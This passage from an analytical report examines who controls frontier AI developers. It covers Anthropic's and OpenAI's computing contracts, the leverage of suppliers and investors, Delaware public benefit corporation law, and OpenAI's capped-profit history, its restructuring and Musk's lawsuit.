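| Nscale | not in Reuters' total | up to 44.6 | In limited cases, such as missed delivery |
| Lambda | not in Reuters' total | about 41.3 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a site |
| AMD | more than 20 | more than 20 | Only if AMD commits a serious breach |
| **Total** | **about 518** | **about 657** | |

Press totals for Anthropic's computing commitments range from $450 billion to more than $800 billion, mostly because they count different things. Reuters' $518 billion is the sum of the six amounts in the September column. The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft deals make up 80 percent of it, the same share that Reuters described as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. By late October Anthropic had enlarged three of its deals by about $53 billion, and adding Nscale and Lambda brings the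 total to $657 billion. Anthropic also expects to take $125 billion to $150 billion of further TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, which would raise the total to between $782 billion and $807 billion. MarketWatch published the upper figure, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

Two lower totals use narrower definitions. The Wall Street Journal's figure of around $450 billion covers cloud agreements but not the equipment leases. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, Fortune's range of $542 billion to $567 billion adds the same future TPU capacity to $417 billion of signed agreements. Anthropic left its own total blank in the October filing. The sum of the Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft rows, about $431 billion, is the most useful measure of how tightly the contracts bind Anthropic,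 because it owes nearly all of that amount whether or not it uses the chips.

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so less is known about its exit terms. Its largest reported contract is with Oracle, for about $300 billion over roughly five years. In October 2025 it promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. It signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services the next month and expanded it by $100 billion in February 2026. Its contracts with CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, came to about $22 billion in 2025. These commitments total roughly $710 billion. The total excludes Stargate, the $500 billion data center project that OpenAI announced with Oracle and SoftBank, because it overlaps with the Oracle contract.

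### What a supplier can do

Suppliers can influence how much computing a developer gets, when it arrives and what it costs. Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, so a delay in getting computing hurts it immediately. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reported that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft because they increasingly saw it as a competitor. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors only that the three companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Anthropic also sells through their clouds, which accounted for 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *Explained*.

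Most of Anthropic's large suppliers cannot easily end their contracts. Neither side can cancel the Broadcom leases unless the other defaults. SpaceX is the exception. The initial periods of its contracts with Anthropic end in January and March 2027, and either company can then leave on 90 days' notice, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). The earliest exits would therefore come at about the end of April and the end of June 2027.

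The SpaceX contracts have become much more important since May, when the agreed price was $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December 2026. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, and the cost is presumably higher now. According to an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts that circulated on X in November, the deal would not last beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite.

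The contracts that protect Anthropic if a supplier tries to back out also limit Anthropic's choices. If it paused training, it would still have to pay Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom. It could reduce the loss by using the idle chips to serve customers, as long as demand continued to exceed supply. Stopping both training and sales would be far more expensive, and that cost would probably influence any board considering it.

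Lenders and guarantors gain some power if a developer runs out of money. If Anthropic defaulted on the TPU leases, Broadcom could take over the leases or have the machines sold. Amazon has agreed to lend up to $15 billion, released in $5 billion portions as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity, which gives Anthropic a reason to keep expanding.

### What an investor can do

Microsoft is the largest outside investor in OpenAI, though its stake has shrunk as OpenAI issued new shares. The stake was about 27 percent in October 2025, 25 percent in June 2026 and 24 percent in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, as Quartz (2026) reported, and SoftBank and Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion each. SoftBank expected its stake to reach about 13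 percent, and Nvidia's investment would be worth about 3.5 percent of OpenAI at the March valuation. None of these investors appoints OpenAI's directors, because that right belongs to the OpenAI Foundation.

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gave it more leverage than its shares did. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and for years was the only cloud provider OpenAI could use. When OpenAI wanted to restructure, it had to negotiate with Microsoft for almost a year, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. Under the October 2025 settlement, Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and to selling its models through Azure until OpenAI achieved AGI.

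That exclusivity lasted six months. After OpenAI made its deal with Amazon, Microsoft reportedly considered suing both companies. Microsoft (2026) instead announced new terms in April:

- OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud, although they normally appear on Azure first.
- Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and other intellectual property through 2032, but no longer exclusively.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, and the payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI achieves AGI.
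- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling OpenAI's models.

OpenAI reportedly pays 20 percent, though neither company has confirmed the figure. The license to use OpenAI's technology may be the most valuable right on the list. Microsoft could keep offering OpenAI's models to its own customers for years even if the two companies fell out. But the license doesn't let Microsoft tell OpenAI what to train.

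Anthropic gave its cloud investors less say in its decisions. Amazon has invested $13 billion and has an option to invest $20 billion more, but its agreement limits it to 12 percent of the company. Amazon has no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. Court filings in 2025 showed that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic, could own no more than 15 percent, and likewise had no votes, board seat or board observer. Both companies hold Anthropic's Class N stock, which becomes ordinary voting stock only when the holder sells it. Google's parent, Alphabet, also received an option to buy up to $10 billion more of this stock when Anthropic went public. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion.

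Microsoft obtained an observer seat on OpenAI's board after the crisis of November 2023, which let it hear the board's discussions but not vote. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the two companies' partnership.

### What competition authorities found

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined three of these partnerships under its merger rules and took no action against any of them. In 2024 it found that Amazon's deal with Anthropic was too small to fall under the rules and that Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic. In March 2025 it said it believed Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. But the rules required a change in the level of control, and the authority did not find that Microsoft's influence had grown into actual control.

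Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission studied the same three partnerships using documents they had ordered the companies to provide. They reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had received varying combinations of revenue shares, exclusivity and consultation rights, and that the developers had to spend much of each investment on the investor's own cloud. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about their partners' technology and business. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

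These findings are now partly out of date. Each authority looked at pairs of companies, but Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have since agreed to invest in both of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon and Microsoft rent computing capacity to both. Each developer now depends less on a single partner, but the same few suppliers have an interest in both.

### Do the suppliers control the developers?

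The best evidence that cloud suppliers and investors might influence a developer without formal control comes from November 2023. Microsoft had no seat or vote on OpenAI's board when it dismissed Sam Altman, yet Microsoft offered to hire him and any employees who followed. Microsoft had the chips and a license to OpenAI's technology, so the offer was a credible threat and helped reverse the board's decision.

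OpenAI then depended on one supplier, Microsoft, and Microsoft has since come to depend on OpenAI too. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, or 11 percent of Microsoft's total. That was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox (Bishop 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). About 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue depended on OpenAI (Corden 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*). Microsoft would therefore hurt itself badly by cutting OpenAI off. Its retreat from exclusivity also suggests that a fast-growing developer can bargain its way out of an unfavorable contract once other suppliers want its business.

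Anthropic can bargain with several competing suppliers, and it wrote software that distributes work among Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. At the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay for more than three years of compute at its third-quarter pace. This would let it outbid most rivals for spare capacity, although little is available. However, these reserves would cover less than a third of its firm commitments.

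Anthropic also depends on Google more than its long list of suppliers suggests. Broadcom's leases are for Google's TPUs, as is the capacity Anthropic expects to add from 2028. Together with the Google contract, they make up about half of the $782 billion to $807 billion total. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic is designing its own chips, which could eventually reduce this dependence. OpenAI has already unveiled an inference chip, but it developed the chip with Broadcom.

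Suppliers can slow a developer down, raise its costs and sometimes obstruct a corporate deal, but their known contracts do not let them order a model's release or choose a chief executive. Microsoft's influence in 2023 was greatest when OpenAI's board and employees were already in conflict, and a supplier would probably have the most influence in a similar crisis.

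## What public benefit corporation law requires

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), so their directors must by law consider more than profit when they oversee decisions such as a model's release. Maryland passed the first law allowing such corporations in 2010, and Delaware followed in 2013. By May 2025, 41 states had one, according to *The new trend in tech* (2025), from the newsletter Project Liberty.

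### The Delaware statute

A PBC is still a for-profit company, and ordinary Delaware corporate law applies to it except where the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter sets a different rule.

The company must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Section 362 defines a public benefit as a good effect, or a reduction of a bad one, on some group or interest other than the shareholders. Artistic, economic, medical and technological effects all count, among others, so nearly any business could find one. The eyewear company Warby Parker, for example, promises access to products that help people see. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's purpose as to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity" and OpenAI's as to "ensure that artificial general intelligence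 benefits all of humanity," partly by doing or funding AI research. It would be hard to prove from either statement that a company should have held back a particular model.

Section 365 requires the board to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. For an AI developer, the people affected could include users, employees and workers who lose their jobs to AI. The statute does not set how much weight each interest should get. On safety and security questions, however, OpenAI's charter requires the board to consider only the mission.

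Directors get strong protection in return. A director satisfies the balancing duty if the decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the interests has not acted in bad faith or breached the duty of loyalty. Delaware lets companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, so a shareholder who won such a case would be more likely to get a court order than money from the directors.

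Section 366 requires a report to shareholders at least every two years. In it, the board must state the objectives it set for promoting the public benefit and the standards it chose for measuring progress, give facts about the results, and assess how well the company did. The company doesn't have to publish the report or hire an outside auditor unless its charter or bylaws require it. Anthropic now has so many shareholders that it could hardly keep its report secret, but OpenAI could keep its own report secret.

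### Who can sue

Under section 365, directors do not owe members of the public a duty merely because those people have an interest in the stated benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic both name humanity as their beneficiary, but a person who thinks either company is endangering humanity cannot sue its directors for failing to meet the balancing requirement. Only shareholders can bring that suit. Section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2 percent of the company's shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

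At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2 percent of OpenAI was worth about $17 billion, so only its largest investors, or a large group of smaller ones, could sue. Anthropic's listing lowered its threshold to $2 million of stock, about a millionth of the company. A charity worried about AI safety could now buy that much and challenge decisions the board makes after that. The threshold depends on shares rather than votes, so Amazon and Google apparently qualify too, although they have no votes at Anthropic.

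Getting into court is easier than winning, however, because the protection for informed and disinterested directors applies no matter who sues.

### Delaying a model or releasing it

Suppose the board of a listed PBC has to decide whether to release a finished model. The company's engineers estimate a 2 percent chance that criminals will use it to cause a disaster, and they think three more months of work would cut the chance to 0.5 percent. The finance department expects the delay to cost $2 billion in profit.

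If the directors valued a dollar of harm to outsiders the same as a dollar of lost profit, they could work out how bad the disaster would have to be to justify the delay:

$2 billion ÷ (0.02 − 0.005) ≈ $133 billion

Nobody can estimate the damage precisely enough to settle the matter, and the statute does not require the board to make this calculation or act on the result.

If the directors read both estimates, question the engineers and vote to wait, a shareholder who sues over the lost $2 billion will probably lose, because the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that a sensible person could approve. After the same meeting, they could instead vote to release, reasoning that customers will benefit, the revenue will pay for safety research and staff will watch for misuse. A shareholder who sues over the danger will probably lose for the same reasons.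 Victims of a disaster might have claims under other laws, such as negligence, but could not sue over how the directors balanced the competing interests.

The directors would be in legal trouble if they had voted without reading the engineers' estimate, or if one of them had invested in a competitor that stood to gain from the delay. A director whose shares in the company would gain value from the release could still vote.

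The directors of a PBC can record in the minutes that they made a decision to protect people outside the company, without having to present it as good business. Managers of ordinary companies have some of the same freedom, but legal and social norms push them toward profit, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Boards and executives do face such decisions. OpenAI, for example, scrapped the release of a model in September 2026 because of security concerns, CNA reported.

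### Selling the company

PBC status makes a bigger difference when a company is for sale. In a 1986 case about the cosmetics company Revlon, Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. They cannot take a lower bid just because they trust that bidder more. Courts also examine a sale more closely than everyday business decisions.

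Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter to Ortutay (2026) for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Gadinis thought Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's offer in 2022, even if they had believed he was the wrong person to police public debate, because he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth.

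A Delaware court first ruled on how the Revlon rule applies to PBCs on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. National Law Review's *Delaware Court Confirms- PBC Directors Need Not Maximize Shareholder Value* (2026) describes how MPower, close to breaching its debt terms, accepted $20 million from two of its lenders. In return, the lenders could convert about $109 million of debt into shares at roughly $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 at MPower's last valuation in 2021. The conversion would give the lenders about 85 percent of the company. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without a shareholder vote, and minority shareholders sued over the price.

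The judge, Nathan Cook, dismissed the case. He held that PBC directors have no duty to get the best price, because pursuing price single-mindedly would conflict with their duty to balance. As the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) put it, they "can and must balance" all the interests. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the statutory protection decided the case because the shareholders had attacked the committee's search for a better price, but not its balancing as a whole. Cook also read the "sound judgment" test as ruling out only corporate waste, which roughly means giving away the company's assets for almost nothing. He left open whether courts should review the sale of a PBC more strictly in future.

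A PBC's board can therefore refuse a rich buyer it distrusts, which Twitter's board could not do. It can also sell the company for a low price, as MPower's directors, the first to benefit from the ruling, had done. The suit was about money, and the court did not have to decide whether the deal was good for MPower's students. Few buyers could afford OpenAI or Anthropic while they are doing well, so the ruling may matter more if either company runs short of cash and, like MPower, has to bargain with its creditors.

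### How xAI gained and lost the status

xAI was a benefit corporation for only about 13 months, under a similar law in Nevada. The state's business register, in SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), shows that X.AI Corp. filed ordinary for-profit articles on March 9, 2023. A printout from the evening of April 14 shows no amendment. Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) reports that the company became a benefit corporation in April, so the change probably came in the second half of the month. xAI's stated purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole." In May 2024 it amended its charter again and dropped the status.

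For more than a year, even people with good reason to check did not notice that xAI was no longer a benefit corporation. OpenAI (2025) described it as a public benefit corporation in counterclaims filed against Musk and xAI in April 2025. xAI's own lawyers called it "a Nevada benefit corporation" in the *Second Amended Complaint* (Toberoff and Parkkinen, 2025), which they filed on May 22, a year after the status had ended. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) used xAI as one of its three case studies of unusual AI companies. The change became public in August 2025.

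Fan and Nguyen note that Musk was xAI's sole director, so no other director could have objected to the change. In 2026, Musk testified in his case against OpenAI that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk," and agreed that this applied to xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

Delaware used to make it harder for a company to give up PBC status. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) subchapter included a section on special votes and on appraisal rights, which let dissenting shareholders have a court set a fair price for their shares. The current statute has no such section. A PBC can now give up its status through an ordinary charter amendment, approved by the board and a majority of the shares, unless its charter sets stricter requirements.

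### How common the form is

Few AI startups become public benefit corporations. The Information, a technology news site, found that only 4 of the 96 American startups in its generative AI database were nonprofits or benefit corporations. The count probably dates from between December 27, 2023 and August 2025. The article is undated, but it mentions xAI's unusual structure, and Naked Capitalism's *How Is It That xAI's (Naïve) Grok Does Not Reveal that xAI* (2025) traces reports of that structure to the earlier date. Andrew Harper, a corporate lawyer, told The Information that startups avoid these forms because the added complexity puts off investors.

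That 4 percent understates the form's importance at the frontier, where the two leading developers are both PBCs. Both have raised money without much difficulty.

### Protection for the public or cover for managers

Supporters of public benefit corporations value the freedom the form gives directors. According to Simmerman and colleagues, a board that informs itself, has no conflicts of interest and acts for a rational purpose should have significant protection. They are not neutral, since their law firm, Wilson Sonsini, helped design Anthropic's trust. But the MPower ruling supports their view, and Anthropic has warned investors that its board may not resolve conflicts in their favor.

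Critics object to the same freedom. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Managers who must balance several interests can defend almost any decision by pointing to whichever interest it served. Fan and Nguyen doubt that unusual corporate structures achieve their stated missions, and they want the law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup. This would make particular directors responsible for safety, but whoever controls the board could still fill the committee with allies, and at xAI Musk would have been its only member.

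Some supporters of PBCs think the form is not enough by itself. Michael Dorff, who wrote a book encouraging companies to adopt it, argued with Whitmer in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* that OpenAI had to commit to more than it had disclosed about its restructuring. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Anthropic's founders treated PBC status as a first step and then added a trust that elects directors. Weiss (2026) uses the term "aligned structuring" for designs that divide control and cash flows so that public interests come before profits. PBC status alone does not change how control and cash flows are divided, because shareholders still receive the profits and normally elect the board.

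Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Directors who gave up billions of dollars for safety would have a strong defense in court, but they could still lose their seats if the people who elect them disagreed.

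## OpenAI's capped-profit structure and why it was abandoned

From 2019 until it became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, OpenAI had a stricter structure, which it called "capped-profit". A nonprofit controlled the business, investors could earn only up to a set limit, and the nonprofit had a right to everything above that limit.

### The 2019 design

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and raised $137 million in cash donations, according to OpenAI (2024). By 2017 its founders believed they would need far more computing power than donations could buy. They discussed several for-profit structures, but Elon Musk insisted on control and a majority of the economic interest, and the other founders would not agree. Musk left the board in February 2018.

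In March 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) announced these terms:

- The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary.
- Investors and employees signed agreements that put OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles, ahead of their own financial stakes.
- Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the subsidiary. Those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, for example on payouts.
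- First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor and expected later caps to be lower.
- Any excess went to the nonprofit.

Investors had no vote on management decisions, as Fortune (2025) noted, and no seats on the board. The board chose its own members, so no outsider could replace them. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* adds that OpenAI could reinvest all its profits until it achieved AGI, and that the board would decide when that had happened.

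### When a cap binds

TechCrunch illustrated the cap with an investment of $10 million:

$10 million × 100 = $1 billion

Suppose the $10 million bought a claim on 1 percent of OpenAI's profits. If OpenAI eventually paid out $60 billion, the investor would receive $600 million and the cap would make no difference. At $100 billion, the investor would reach the $1 billion cap. At $300 billion, the uncapped share would be $3 billion, so the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. The nonprofit's claim was therefore worth something only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable.

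Later investors had much lower caps. Microsoft's became public in the lawsuit that Musk brought against OpenAI, in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*:

| Date | Microsoft invested | Maximum return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first | 6 |
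| **Total** | **$13 billion** | **$92 billion** | **7** |

The multiples fit Sam Altman's 2021 remark, recorded in *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, that the cap was "single digits now." The total also matches the $92 billion return that Microsoft's president projected in a January 2023 memo, according to GeekWire.

Investors as a group were further from their cap. The cap for OpenAI LP as a whole was "north of $250 billion," and investors had to receive that much before the nonprofit received a share of the rest. OpenAI's 2019 announcement did not mention this number.

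OpenAI also loosened the caps. Microsoft's $60 billion limit was to rise by 20 percent a year from January 2025:

limit after *t* increases = $60 billion × 1.2^*t*

The cap would reach $124 billion after four increases, $372 billion after ten and $924 billion after fifteen. The Economist reported the same yearly rise for investors' caps in general, but the court order confirms it only for Microsoft's 2023 investment. A cap that grows this fast limits returns only if large profits come early or grow even faster.

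By October 2025, however, Microsoft could plausibly have reached its caps. Its new stake was worth about $135 billion, while its old caps totaled $104 billion. That total includes one yearly increase but excludes a small investment from late 2024. The comparison is rough because a stake's market value is not a payout, and investors already knew that the caps would be removed.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

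On November 17, 2023, the board used its legal control to dismiss Altman. It had six members: Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. At other directors' request, Sutskever had written a report in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI. He and the three outside directors voted 4–0 for the dismissal, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Microsoft had invested more than $10 billion, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the decision only a few minutes before Altman did.

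The board had not prepared for the staff's reaction. By November 20, the vast majority of the company's roughly 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned. Microsoft's offer to hire them made the threat credible.

Many of the employees also had a lot of money at stake. They held profit participation units, which are claims on OpenAI's profits, and a planned sale would have let them cash in some of these at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. *OpenAI governance by force*, by the investment research firm Sacra, estimated that an engineer with two years at OpenAI had about $8 million of units to sell. The profit cap did little to weaken this incentive, because the money would have come from selling at the current price rather than from extreme profits decades later. Some employees presumably also trusted Altman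 more than the board.

Five days after the dismissal, the board voted to bring Altman back. Sutskever voted for his return. In 2026 he testified that it was "a Hail Mary" and that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

Altman and other insiders also asked Nadella about candidates for a new board. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, formerly of Google, and Bing Gordon, formerly of Amazon's board, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later became a director. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his advice, but the new directors had good reason to listen after the previous board's failed attempt to oust Altman.

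The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. In March 2024 the firm attributed it to a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman rather than to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Sutskever's report fits this finding only partly, since he had complained about safety as well as honesty. But directors who think their chief executive lies can't rely on what he tells them about safety, so the two complaints are hard to separate.

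The nonprofit's position was also weak because, after creating the subsidiary in 2019, it had moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. The board still controlled the subsidiary and could legally have let the staff go, but that would have left the company with valuable models and few people to develop or run them.

### From capped profits to ordinary shares

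In February 2022, before the crisis, Altman shared plans with Microsoft to restructure OpenAI, partly to remove the nonprofit "from formal control." The stated reason was to reduce "private benefit risk," the legal danger that a charity ends up serving private interests.

Investors later made their funding conditional on a change of structure. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would reportedly turn into debt if the company did not convert within two years. SoftBank's much larger commitment the following spring also depended partly on a conversion. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, put the amount that investors could have reclaimed at $26.6 billion.

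In December 2024, OpenAI published its plan to replace the capped-profit structure, writing that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness." A public benefit corporation would have run the business. The nonprofit would have lost control, but it would have owned shares in the corporation and done charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI also complained that the old structure did not let the board directly consider investors' interests, a feature it had advertised as a safeguard in 2019.

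Former employees, charities and Musk opposed the plan. More importantly, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could challenge it. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The business would still become a public benefit corporation, with ordinary stock and no profit caps. Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati reported that OpenAI believed this would satisfy its commitment to investors such as SoftBank and Thrive Capital.

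Altman said that capped profits had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies." Obsolete found this unconvincing because the caps cost investors nothing if competition keeps OpenAI's profits below them, so investors would have little reason to demand their removal. That is a good objection, but investors may pay for even a small chance of an enormous return, and a separate cap for each investor makes shares awkward to value and trade.

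The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to oppose it if OpenAI met a list of conditions. Microsoft, which could also have blocked the deal, consented. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company and kept the right to appoint its directors. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the stake at about $130 billion. SoftBank approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment.

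Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the conversion, found the result substantially better than the December 2024 plan. OpenAI's old operating agreement, however, required the business to put its charitable mission above everything else, not just balance it against other interests. The coalition had pointed out earlier in 2025 that a change of legal form would remove this requirement.

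### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in August 2024 and later added Microsoft as a defendant. He had donated about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and argued that he gave it on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly. His main claim was breach of charitable trust, which means using donations for a purpose other than the one they were given for. He also accused OpenAI of fraud and unjust enrichment, and Microsoft of helping it.

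Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt the conversion in March 2025. She called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she nevertheless sent the case to trial because the two sides disputed facts that a jury should weigh.

Musk's best evidence was private notes that Brockman wrote in November 2017, just after he and Altman had assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit. Brockman wrote that if they switched to a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie." He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk. A few months later Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans.

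OpenAI had evidence that Musk knew about the for-profit subsidiary and had once wanted something similar. He had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. Altman sent him draft terms for the subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither. But the judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the size of the profit cap or how much the nonprofit had transferred to the subsidiary. OpenAI's lawyers also argued that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations, as The Decoder (2026) reported.

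The trial lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors concluded that any harm to Musk had occurred before the cutoff dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim.

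Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal will be difficult because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Fortune, 2026). Musk's company xAI was already pursuing a separate appeal there in July, over trade secrets (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026).

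The jurors answered questions only about the time limits, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its donors or whether the nonprofit got a fair price for giving up its claim to profits above the caps. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the for-profit company to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos, according to Daily Journal. The attorneys general could have asked a court to rule on the restructuring, but they negotiated conditions instead.

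### Whether the nonprofit got a fair price

Critics argue that the nonprofit gave away its most valuable asset. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says the caps already entitled the nonprofit to the vast majority of OpenAI's cash flows. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, by the blogger Zvi, makes a similar case. OpenAI answers that the nonprofit now owns a stake worth more than $100 billion, which gains value as the company grows, and that the company can raise the capital its mission requires.

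Who is right depends largely on how profitable OpenAI becomes. The simplified calculation below compares the two arrangements. It assumes that under the old one, investors collected everything up to their combined caps and the nonprofit received the rest. The caps total $250 billion in one version, close to the figure disclosed in court, and $1 trillion in the other, to allow for later investors and yearly increases. Under the new arrangement, the nonprofit receives a constant 26 percent.

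| Total profit paid out | Nonprofit's old share, caps of $250 billion | Nonprofit's old share, caps of $1 trillion | Nonprofit's new share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $0 | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $250 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit does equally well under both arrangements when total profit equals the combined caps divided by 0.74, which is about $340 billion with the lower caps and $1.35 trillion with the higher ones. The nonprofit gains from the restructuring if profit is below that point and loses if profit is above it, with the loss growing quickly as profit rises.

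The Foundation will receive more shares if OpenAI's value rises more than tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI did not state how many, but a person involved in the talks told The Information that the extra shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars at a valuation of $5 trillion. They would make up only a small part of the gap in the last row. The Foundation's 26 percent stake may shrink as OpenAI issues new shares.

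Some critics use much larger numbers. Obsolete used economist Anton Korinek's models of what AGI could be worth to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion, of which Microsoft would have received less than 1 percent under the old caps. Zvi calls that calculation "deeply silly," but still thinks most of OpenAI's potential profit lies in futures where it makes more than $1 trillion. He is probably right that the nonprofit's old claim was most valuable in those futures. But the caps were set to rise each year, so if such profits took 15 years to arrive, Microsoft could have received more than $900 billion of them from its 2023 investment alone.

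Zvi also argues that control of OpenAI was worth 20 to 40 percent of the company, before counting any profits. This argument is weaker, because the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the directors and so did not sell its control outright.

OpenAI's argument about raising capital is harder to test. The company told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined because of its nonprofit governance. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, had argued that a cap of 100 times the investment hardly limited OpenAI's ability to raise money. But new investors were offered lower caps. Microsoft's 2023 cap was six times its investment, which is low for a risky startup.

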